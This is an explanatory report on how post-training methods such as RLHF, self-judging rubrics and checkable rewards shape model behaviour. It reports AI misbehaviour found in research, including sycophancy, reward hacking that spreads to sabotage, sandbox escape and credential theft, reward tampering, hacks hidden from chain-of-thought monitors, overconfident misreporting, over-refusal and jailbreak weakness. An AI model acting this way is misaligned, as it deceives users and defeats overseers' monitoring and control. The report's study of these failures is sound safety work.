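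A critic's judgements can drift if nothing external corrects them, so Moonshot kept updating the critic on the model's answers to tasks with checkable results. This should help the critic recognise a faulty argument. It is less clear that learning to spot a wrong calculation also improves its judgement of a poem, and *Kimi K2* includes no test of this.

Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may make the model sound certain when it should be cautious, because they penalised phrases such as "I might be wrong" and rewarded direct, single answers. A written criterion applies to every answer, including those for which the people who wrote it would have made an exception.

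By 17 July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on Chatbot Arena, based on more than 3,000 user votes. That ranking reflects the whole training pipeline, and the effect of self-criticism can't be isolated because Moonshot did not publish a version trained without it.

### DeepSeek-V4: one network writes and judges

DeepSeek-R1 still used scalar reward models for general requests. *DeepSeek-V4* abandons them, on the grounds that they require extensive human annotation. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek instead prepared prompts with rubrics and had the model in training grade its own answers. The procedure has four steps:

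1. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The same network, now acting as judge, reads the answers, reasons about them and scores them with the help of the rubric.
3. GRPO uses the scores to make the better answers more likely.
4. Reinforcement learning also trains the network on the judging itself, so that one set of weights improves at both jobs.

DeepSeek did this while training its specialists, so the released model learned the resulting preferences through distillation.

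According to DeepSeek, the model's reasoning ability also improves its judgements, which makes the scoring robust. DeepSeek also reports better performance with only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can extend them to new tasks by reasoning. Another probable advantage is that the judge changes along with the model being trained. A frozen reward model learned from older answers, so it may have to score kinds of answer it has never scored before as training continues.

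The writer and the judge may share the same blind spots. If the network has learned a false date for a battle, it will write the wrong date and then mark it correct. A separate judge also makes mistakes, but is less likely to make the same ones. Training both roles together could also make the judge more lenient. Leniency towards one particular fault would do harm, because answers with that fault would score higher relative to the others. Raising every score equally would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

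Human annotations could limit this drift by giving the judgements something external to match. *DeepSeek-V4* does not specify how many annotations DeepSeek used or exactly how it rewarded the judgements. The method worked well enough for a leading open model, but the paper includes no scores for a model trained with a conventional reward model and more human labels, so the only support for the method's claimed advantage over the older approach is DeepSeek's description.

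Moonshot, DeepSeek and NVIDIA all use written judgements, but they rely on people to different degrees:

| | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4 | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The model itself | The model itself | A separate model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B |
| Written guidance | Three kinds of rubric | Rubrics | Principles |
| Human input | Preference data and hand-written rubrics | A small set of annotations | Public and newly collected preferences |
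| Outside check on the judge | Tasks with checkable results | Not specified in detail | Human choices between answers |

### Does preference training still improve a reasoning model?

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* provides the clearest measurements. NVIDIA took one checkpoint and trained it either by RLHF, with the generative judge, or by multi-teacher distillation. It tested both on ArenaHard v2, which has one set of difficult requests and another of creative writing tasks:

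| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

RLHF raised the creative writing score by about 31 points and the score on hard prompts by 9. One would expect this pattern if preference training mainly supplies what checkable rewards can't. Nearly all the gain came in the first 100 steps.

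Small differences on this test mean little. Nemotron 3 Super scored 73.9 on the hard prompts and a compressed version of it scored 76.1, although compression shouldn't make a model better. The one-point fall between steps 100 and 160 may therefore be noise, but the overall gains are far too large to be noise. As with R1's chat scores, a more serious concern is that language models supplied both the training reward and the test grades, so some of the improvement could reflect tastes that people don't share.

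In this experiment, distillation matched or beat RLHF in a third of the steps, but it still relied on preference training. One of the three teachers had gone through RLHF, starting from the SFT checkpoint, and distillation passed on what that model had learned. The 52 steps don't include training that teacher. NVIDIA also ran a further, short stage of RLHF on the distilled model.

Nemotron 3 Super ends its reinforcement learning with a separate RLHF stage, which NVIDIA added to improve instruction-following, robustness and overall interaction quality. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports scores only for the finished model, so the stage's contribution is unknown. It would also be hard to isolate, because the judge used in this stage had already supplied some of the rewards in the earlier stage with checkable tasks. The finished model scored well below OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on the hard prompts,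 where GPT-OSS-120B scored 90.3, so a closing RLHF stage doesn't guarantee a high score for chat.

None of these reports compares two finished reasoning models that differ only in whether they had preference training. The Nemotron-Cascade 2 figures come closest, but they show what RLHF adds to one checkpoint partway through a pipeline. Later stages might have produced some of the same gain, or undone it.

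### Why the order matters

Dedicated preference training usually comes late and doesn't last long. DeepSeek-R1 used preference rewards only in its last 400 steps. According to NVIDIA's training guide, Nemotron 3 Super went through three rounds of training on checkable rewards and two on software engineering before RLHF, which penalized long answers. Nemotron-Cascade 2's RLHF stage took about 30 steps, compared with about 180 for training it to follow checkable instructions.

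A judge is easier to exploit than an answer key, which is one reason to keep the stage short, as with R1. NVIDIA's use of the KL penalty fits this explanation. Its *RLHF (Stage 3)*, a page of instructions for repeating the final stage, sets the penalty at 0.0001 for RLHF, to protect skills the model has already learned, and at zero for the earlier stages. The instructions also mix in some tasks that check whether the model calls software tools correctly. Nemotron-Cascade 2 used a penalty 300 times as strong during RLHF and none in the earlier reinforcement learning stages.

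NVIDIA found that training Nemotron-Cascade 2 to follow exact instructions could lower its chat quality, as measured by ArenaHard, while later RLHF hardly changed its instruction-following. It therefore trained instruction-following first and used the later stages, including RLHF, to recover chat quality.

That finding depends on how a laboratory runs RLHF. NVIDIA trained the model only on answers with a chain of thought. When it included answers without one, chat scores improved slightly more, but instruction-following dropped so much that the model couldn't fully recover. The best order of training stages can also change between model generations. The first Nemotron-Cascade did not begin with instruction-following, and NVIDIA changed the order after improving the SFT data and adding harder tasks.

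Preference training doesn't have to come last either. Nemotron-Cascade 2 was trained on long documents, competitive programming and software repair after RLHF. Nemotron 3 Super's judge was also used during the stage with checkable rewards, so "late and short" describes the dedicated RLHF stage better than it describes all use of preferences.

### Replaced, or moved elsewhere?

There is a good case that RLHF is being phased out. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces a gradual decline in its use. Meta trained Llama 2 with PPO against two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For Llama 3, it used a reward model only to select answers for fine-tuning, followed by DPO. DeepSeek-R1's training then centred on checkable rewards. In the Interconnects discussion, Lambert says that some human preference data is probably still used, but guesses that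 synthetic data now has a much bigger role. He also notes that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V4 has no scalar reward model at all, and NVIDIA's small Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has no RLHF stage.

The opposing view is that human judgement has moved earlier in the process. People at Moonshot write rubrics, and NVIDIA trains its judges on human votes. Summaries of a pipeline can also omit preference training. The Interconnects summary of Nemotron 3 Ultra lists only SFT and distillation, but the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* lists a generative reward model "used for RLHF" among its released models. NVIDIA's larger Nemotron 3.5 Super, from October 2026, still has an RLHF stage.

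Part of this disagreement is about what "RLHF" means. If it means reinforcement learning with a reward derived from human preferences, NVIDIA still practises it. DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness training hardly qualifies, because a model labelled the preference pairs. DeepSeek-V4 falls somewhere in between, depending on how much its small set of human annotations contributes. The InstructGPT arrangement, in which the main reward was a single score from a model trained on contractors' choices, has clearly declined.

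A laboratory could test whether assistants would get worse without new human judgements by training two judges, one on labels from people and the other on labels from a model, with everything else the same. It would then train an assistant with each judge and ask people to compare the two assistants blind. If people had no preference, the human labels would be replaceable. DeepSeek could also vary the number of human annotations. If quality stopped improving after a few hundred, the annotations would mainly be giving the judge a starting point. If quality improved steadily, the model would still depend on them.

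Rubrics would need the same test, since a model could write them too, and people would again have to do the final comparison.

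## How does the choice of training change a model's behaviour?

A reward measures only a few properties of an answer, but training also spreads whatever tends to accompany high scores. The simplified model behind Liu's theorem, in which strategies gain probability according to their average reward, makes this exact. If a share s of answers to a prompt has some trait, training changes that share at the rate

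ds/dτ = s(1 − s)(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the average reward of answers with the trait and r₀ that of answers without it. Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user and score 0.2 higher on average. The rate is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.018, and it rises to 0.05 once half the answers flatter. Flattery spreads even if nobody meant to reward it. Real networks add a complication, because the same weights serve every task and a habit learned on one can appear in another.

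The reward may have little to do with why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning. The cause could be the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples or another change made at the same time. The best evidence comes from comparing two runs that differ only in the suspected signal, but such pairs are rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is new, and most arguments on the subject are still qualitative.

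### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Preference training is usually suspected as the cause, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

OpenAI met the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

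Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change shifts 20% of the total weight to user ratings, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If two such changes shift 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

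OpenAI's pre-launch tests missed the problem, and none of them measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the model. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward, so it was a poor way to find a fault in that data.

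OpenAI made this diagnosis of its own product and describes it as an early assessment. The company published no comparison with a model trained without the ratings. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed human preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Optimising answers against a preference model sometimes favoured agreement over truthfulness. But some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so preference rewards can't be the only cause.

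OpenAI responded immediately by introducing a new system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) and returning to the earlier model. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would treat personality faults as reasons to block a release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its core training techniques. Moonshot's rule against opening with praise, described in the previous section, is more direct but addresses only one symptom of sycophancy.

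### Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour

Checkable rewards are harder to earn through flattery, but a model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task. In programming, for example, it may end the test program early with a code that signals success. The immediate result is bad software, but Anthropic has also studied whether a model that learns such tricks starts to misbehave elsewhere.

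In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, through either synthetic documents or its prompt. They then trained it on real programming environments that Anthropic had used and knew could be exploited. The model learned to hack, and at about the same point in training, its scores worsened on tests of other misbehaviour that nobody had trained it to show. When the team asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

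In the 2025 study, the wider misbehaviour rose when the model began to hack during reinforcement learning, well after it had been trained on the synthetic documents. This timing suggests that the hacking caused the misbehaviour, though the documents are another possible cause. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues had found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing Claude's tendency to hack can raise or lower the amount of hacking, even if they don't demonstrate any.

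MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary RLHF safety training. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, probably because the safety prompts were themselves chat-like. RLHF lowers the probability of bad behaviour that appears in the sampled answers, and a model cannot sabotage a code repository in a conversation about ethics. The training could therefore succeed by teaching the model to behave well only in chat. Anthropic had seen a similar limit in 2024, when models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks overwrote their own reward at similar rates with or without harmlessness training.

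Three remedies worked in the 2025 experiments. Preventing the reward hacks stopped them from leading to other misbehaviour, and so did more varied safety training that included agentic situations. The third remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the team told the model in the system prompt during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, so this remedy doesn't produce better software. But the model's misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%, in a controlled comparison where only the prompt changed. This is probably because the model no longer learns to break rules in general when hacking is permitted.

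In 2026, Anthropic tested the idea on a much larger run. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 production environments it knew to be hackable, to simulate a lab that had made no serious effort to prevent hacking. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to obtain an answer key. In one simulation it did so after describing the target as real. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The checkpoint the run started from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

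The misbehaviour was narrower this time. The model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when bad behaviour would have earned nothing. Anthropic found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. Ordinary behavioural tests are therefore less useful, because a test with no visible score may not reveal the misbehaviour.

Comparing the model with its starting checkpoint shows what the whole run did, but it doesn't separate the effects of the hacking from those of so much additional reinforcement learning. A run of the same length on repaired environments would separate them. Anthropic tentatively thinks that hacking during training plausibly contributed to real incidents in 2026, in which AI agents escaped test environments and attacked other systems. In its assessment of those incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of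 misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking exercise that is deliberately misconfigured so that the model can't solve it within the rules, and it is repairing or removing environments that encourage misbehaviour. It expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models improve.

### Readable reasoning

A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the reasoning. R1-Zero was trained with such a reward and produced disorderly text that mixed languages, but this alone doesn't show that the reward was the cause. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the pretraining data, which was mostly Chinese and English, was a contributing factor.

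DeepSeek's test of the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model is better evidence. Both versions had been trained on R1's readable solutions, but only the one with the reward kept to a single language. Reinforcement learning can therefore erode a readable style that a model learned through SFT. The reward also made the model slightly worse at programming, which suggests that mixing languages may even help a little. If so, a reward based only on outcomes would favour mixing.

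The main R1 pipeline had the same weakness. Some of Dev2's output was still chaotic after the cold start and the language reward, so DeepSeek filtered it before the next round of SFT. For general requests, the team also asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting. SFT made the output legible again partly because people and programs had selected legible text to train on.

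### Reasoning that omits what matters

Developers also read chains of thought to detect misbehaviour, but clear prose isn't enough for this, because a model could write a tidy derivation while leaving out the shortcut that produced its answer. In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues examined two indirect measures at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They looked at how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. A model that does well on either could more easily hide something from a reader.

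A model's ability to reason without a chain of thought and its control over its chain of thought respond to different training stages. Models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the chain of thought. So when a new model writes down less of its reasoning, the cause may be better pretraining, with little contribution from reinforcement learning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and what fine-tuned models can do without visible reasoning.

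The finding about reinforcement learning appears to contradict earlier work. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' control over their chain of thought fell quickly as they received more post-training. A model with low control fails to follow simple instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, even when it can follow them in its final answer. According to The Decoder, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards reduced this control by more than a factor of ten.

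The disagreement may come from differences in what the training rewards. A reward for mathematics does not depend on whether a model follows instructions about how to reason, so its ability to follow them can decline. Training on other data can strengthen that ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fine-tuned open reasoning models on examples whose reasoning followed the user's instructions. The models then followed instructions better on a separate test of control over reasoning. Because this was SFT, the result also suggests that a laboratory could increase such control unintentionally through its choice of examples.

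A more direct danger arises when the reward depends on the chain of thought. Google examined a training run in which this had happened and reported the results in its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the thoughts were hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes pressure on the thoughts a much more convincing cause than reinforcement learning in general, though the run was small and Google did not use it for a production model.

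OpenAI has reported a less alarming case, in which it accidentally gave graders the chains of thought of models in training during some reinforcement learning runs. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't exclude effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agrees with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake. The results may differ from those of Google's run because the graders' scores depended on the chains of thought to a different degree. OpenAI expects that enough training pressure on chains of thought would damage monitorability, and it still aims to keep them away from graders.

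DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only R1's final answer, while its safety reward model scored the reasoning as well. This rewards the model for keeping unsafe text out of its reasoning, which protects users who can read it but may also remove warning signs that a monitor would need.

Training may be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output, in the sense of mutual information. For a prompt x, chain c and output y, the mutual information is the average of

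log [ p(y | x, c) / p(y | x) ]

If an output has a probability of 20% without the chain of thought and 80% with it, that case contributes log 4, or 1.39, to the objective. A chain that gives no information about the output contributes zero. The objective needs no labels or monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy a particular monitor. The team tested it on three models whose reasoning it had deliberately made less monitorable, one by compressing the chains, one by training against a monitor and one with synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. These tests don't show whether the improvement would survive a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards.

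### Guessing instead of abstaining

Most checkable rewards give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, zero, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining and sometimes scores better. Suppose a model answers a hard problem 16 times, with one lucky guess, 14 wrong guesses and one "I don't know". Under GRPO, the lucky guess gets an advantage of 3.87, and every other answer, including the "I don't know", gets −0.26.

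*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) measured how reinforcement learning changes a model's responses to unanswerable questions, which it should decline to answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of the questions in UWMP, a set of unanswerable mathematics problems, before reinforcement learning and only 8% afterwards. Refusals also fell in the other three models tested and on two further sets of questions. One of those sets was factual, so the effect extended beyond mathematics.

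The comparison uses the same models before and after one stage, which makes that stage a likely cause but doesn't show which part of it is responsible. The reward may have favoured guessing, or training on solvable problems may have taught the models that every question has an answer. The stage may instead have weakened the caution they learned in earlier fine-tuning. One could separate the first two explanations by keeping the problems fixed and changing only the penalty for wrong answers.

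In the study, replacing about 10% of the training data with synthetic, unanswerable mathematics problems restored much of the models' tendency to abstain, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The replacement changes both the data and what earns a reward, so the result supports the general diagnosis but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Another option is to penalise wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −0.5, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds one third. The penalty is difficult to choose because a large one would discourage attempts at hard problems, on which early successes are rare and valuable.

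### Diversity of answers

The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies an answer's original probability by exp(r/β), which predicts that preference training will narrow a model's output. Suppose two good answers were equally likely at first and have rewards of 1.0 and 1.2. With β at 0.1, this small difference in reward makes the second answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the first, giving it 88% of their combined probability. A larger β preserves more variety but reduces the improvement from training.

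Experimental results match the prediction. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF on summarisation and instruction-following. RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike the training data, but their outputs varied substantially less. The comparison holds the base model and the task fixed, so it is stronger evidence of reduced variety than the common impression that chat assistants sound alike.

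In theory, a reward for correctness should do less harm to the variety of a model's solutions, because two correct solutions earn the same reward and their relative probabilities stay the same. But in practice, training uses small groups of sampled answers, and most groups don't include a rare method. Which methods become more likely then depends on chance, and a rare one can vanish over thousands of updates.

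The falling pass@256 scores that Chen and colleagues and Yue and colleagues measured fit this account. These before-and-after results on the same models measure the variety of successful solutions, but not whether a model's stories or opinions have become more uniform, which matters more to many users. Mistral saw a large drop in entropy after SFT on reasoning traces, so reinforcement learning isn't the only stage that narrows output.

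### Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks

DeepSeek published unusually detailed safety results for R1, though only for the finished model. It wrote 20 questions for each of 28 kinds of risk, in Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o classified each answer as unsafe, safe or a refusal. In a sample, its verdicts matched human ones more than 95% of the time. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, so their scores without an external filter are the most useful comparison:

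| Share of answers (%) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: discrimination | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| Unsafe: illegal activity | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| Unsafe: harmful behaviour | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Unsafe: moral and ethical issues | 13.1 | 16.9 |
| Unsafe: all categories | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| Refused: all categories | 8.1 | 5.6 |

R1 was no worse on discrimination but much worse on crime and physical or psychological harm. Jailbreak prompts widened the overall gap from about 8 points to about 50. DeepSeek also warns that R1's stronger reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable.

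The two models differ in almost every post-training stage, so the comparison cannot show whether reinforcement learning on reasoning problems caused the result. R1's fine-tuning data, which was mostly mathematics and code, could also explain it, as could its safety reward, which was used for only 400 steps.

Most of the 32-point safety gap between R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, came from R1's visible reasoning, even though the safety reward had covered that text. Without its filter, R1 scored 35.0% for safety when the graders saw the chain of thought and 58.0% when they didn't, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.0%. DeepSeek attributes much of R1's poor result to copyright-related requests, such as those for song lyrics, so the score shouldn't be read as a measure of physical danger.

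Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. R1's score on C-SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese, fell from 66.9% to 63.7% in the last training stage, the only one with a safety reward. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* attributed the drop to refusals after safety training and said the model could score above 70% without that training. This is closer to a controlled comparison than DeepSeek's other safety evidence, but it shows a drawback of safety training without showing the benefit.

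DeepSeek's remedy is a filter outside the model. It checks each request against a list of keywords and sends flagged conversations to DeepSeek-V3, which reviews them against 11 written standards and can have the answer withdrawn. On the 1,120 questions, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers to 8.5% but raised refusals to 27.3%. The share of answers that were both safe and informative fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. OpenAI's o1 reached a similar unsafe rate of 9.0% by refusing half the questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 10.7% and refused only 3.6%. The o1 and Claude results may include the companies' own filters, so they can't be credited to a training method.

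### Suspected causes and remedies

| Behaviour | Suspected signal | Strength of evidence | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Preference rewards, especially user ratings | Moderate: OpenAI's own diagnosis, supported by experiments with preference models | Rebalance the rewards; test for sycophancy before release |
| Reward hacking that spreads | Checkable rewards with exploitable checks | Strong in Anthropic's experiments, including a controlled change of prompt; tentative for the 2026 incidents | Repair the environments; use agentic safety training; inoculation prompting |
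| Unreadable reasoning | Rewards for the final answer alone | Controlled for language mixing in one 7-billion-parameter model; otherwise before-and-after | Language reward; SFT on readable reasoning |
| Hacks missing from the reasoning | Rewards that depend on the chain of thought | One small run with a comparison run; OpenAI found no clear effect in its own models | Hide the reasoning from graders; reward informative reasoning |
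| Guessing | No credit for abstaining; only solvable problems | Before-and-after in four models; exact cause not isolated | Add unanswerable problems |
| Less varied answers | Preference rewards; long training on checkable rewards | Controlled comparison for RLHF; before-and-after for checkable rewards | Stay closer to the base model; train on unsolved problems |
| Unsafe answers and weak jailbreak resistance | Post-training dominated by reasoning | Weak: R1 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in many stages | External filter, at the cost of more refusals |

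## What do the closed laboratories say about their pipelines?

Tracing a behaviour to a training signal is hardest for the models that most people use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and publish nothing as detailed as DeepSeek's report on R1. Their main public account is the system card, which is released with a model and covers its training, abilities and safety tests. Little of the card is about training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, covers the training data, the training process and the paid crowd workers in one of its more than 190 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, devotes about a page to training and more than 25 to how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

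Both companies reveal more in other chapters of the same cards, and in a form they publish under the EU's AI Act.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI writes in the card's training section that its reasoning models are "trained to reason through reinforcement learning". They produce a long internal chain of thought before responding, and learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The section does not mention supervised fine-tuning, human preferences, a reward model or an answer key.

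This description would fit R1 as well as R1-Zero, which had no SFT. It confirms that reinforcement learning took place and describes the resulting behaviour, but doesn't specify which model the run started from or what earned a reward. It is also about OpenAI's reasoning models as a group rather than Astra specifically.

OpenAI gives slightly more detail in the card's safety overview, where it reports alignment work that ranged from the mix of pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". So OpenAI changed how it grades answers to make the model behave better, but "grading" could mean several things. OpenAI may have fixed tests that a model could cheat, in which case the reward would still be checkable. It may have had a language model score answers against written rules, which is closer to AI feedback. Or it may have added penalties for unsafe actions.

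Other chapters describe training where it supports a safety claim. OpenAI built protections for users under 18 into post-training, and it trained the model to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as high-risk. It also used adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red writes malicious instructions and the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. On one test with instructions hidden in outside content, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, to test whether the resistance carried over to new attacks. In these passages, OpenAI discloses where some of the training prompts came from, but not whether the model imitated good responses or was rewarded for them.

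According to OpenAI's published contents list, the alignment chapter also has a section titled "Alignment Values Training", so the short training section isn't the company's only statement on the subject.

OpenAI's wording has changed within a year. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, listed among its data sources information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The training section for Astra has no such phrase. However, OpenAI's EU form for Astra describes hiring experienced professionals to create training data, so people are still part of the process.

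### Anthropic and Claude Opus 5

Anthropic writes that after pretraining, Opus 5 went through "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning". The aim was an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic also says that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

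This may describe SFT followed by RLHF, but the wording doesn't establish either. "Fine-tuning" can refer to any further training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), for example, describes summarisation models that went through reinforcement learning with no supervised stage. The crowd workers' preferences could be used to train a reward model or to compare finished versions of a model. The paragraph is also about Anthropic's models in general rather than a particular one.

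*Constitutional AI* described Anthropic's procedure step by step in 2022. The 2026 card also refers to the constitution, but it gives the purpose of training without the method, so a reader can't tell how much of the 2022 procedure Anthropic still uses.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the EU form for Opus 5, is more direct. It lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among both the text and the images in the training data. This confirms that preferences played some part in the model's reinforcement learning, which the card's training section does not. It is still unclear whether the preferences came from people or a language model. DeepSeek used a language model to label all the helpfulness pairs for R1, and those pairs would also count as preference data.

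The cards also contain a hint about safety training. During training, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of each model, without safeguards, for some tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes such a version as having "reduced safety training". Anthropic can therefore reduce at least some of the safety training while keeping most of the model's abilities. This training could be a separate stage or a share of the data in a mixed run.

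Anthropic has not given a fuller account of its training pipeline with its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are one underlying model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between its training section and those of earlier cards.

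Even a specific statement about training can be wrong at first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally reported that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract puzzles. Anthropic then corrected the card to say that it had mixed the public training and test sets and split them again, although the reported scores came from a semi-private set that it had not trained on. OpenAI revised its Astra card six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It is therefore worth checking a card's change log before quoting it.

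### What Anthropic's training review reveals

The card's alignment chapter has the most informative passage about Opus 5's reinforcement learning. Anthropic searched the training records for reward hacking and unexpected behaviour, because those records are the most abundant evidence of how a new model acts. It used tools to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase, across thousands of environments. Claude models then read about 400 of those episodes in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims.

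Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says it screened 15% of reinforcement learning transcripts. If the two figures describe the same sample, the full set would contain about 10 million episodes. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over its whole run (10,400 steps of 512 answers). The comparison is loose because a software-editing episode can involve far more work than answering a mathematics problem.

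The examples show how varied the tasks were:

- In a visual puzzle about folding a cube, the model had to pick one of several options.
- In a programming task, it had to estimate how likely a body of code was to compile.
- In a longer session, a user asked it to explain a command-line feature that it had built earlier.

A program could check the first against an answer key, and could probably score the second by trying to compile the code. The third has no obvious answer key. The user had asked only for an explanation, but the model found a bug and fixed it without asking. Anthropic notes that this episode "was not rewarded", but doesn't say why, or whether a program, a language model or a person made that decision.

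The clearest problem in the review was overconfidence. In its private reasoning about the cube puzzle, the model chose option B because B seemed to be the typical answer to such puzzles. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, as if it had worked this out. Most such cases involved mathematics. The pattern would fit a reward that gives no credit for abstaining, but Anthropic doesn't publish the scoring rule for these tasks, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

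### Disclosures that follow mistakes

Much of the public evidence about rewards in closed models comes from accounts of failures. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI disclosed that it had used a reward based on user ratings, and it later reported that graders had accidentally seen some models' chains of thought. In both cases, OpenAI revealed more about what earned a reward than it does in Astra's training section.

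Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon similarly describes an experiment with rewards that depend on the chain of thought. The run didn't produce a released model and is weak evidence about Gemini 4's own pipeline. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasts Anthropic's 150-page card with Google's short overview for Gemini 3 Pro, which often mentioned a safety test without giving its results. This criticism is about safety tests, not training methods, and Mowshowitz also found several such omissions in Anthropic's card.

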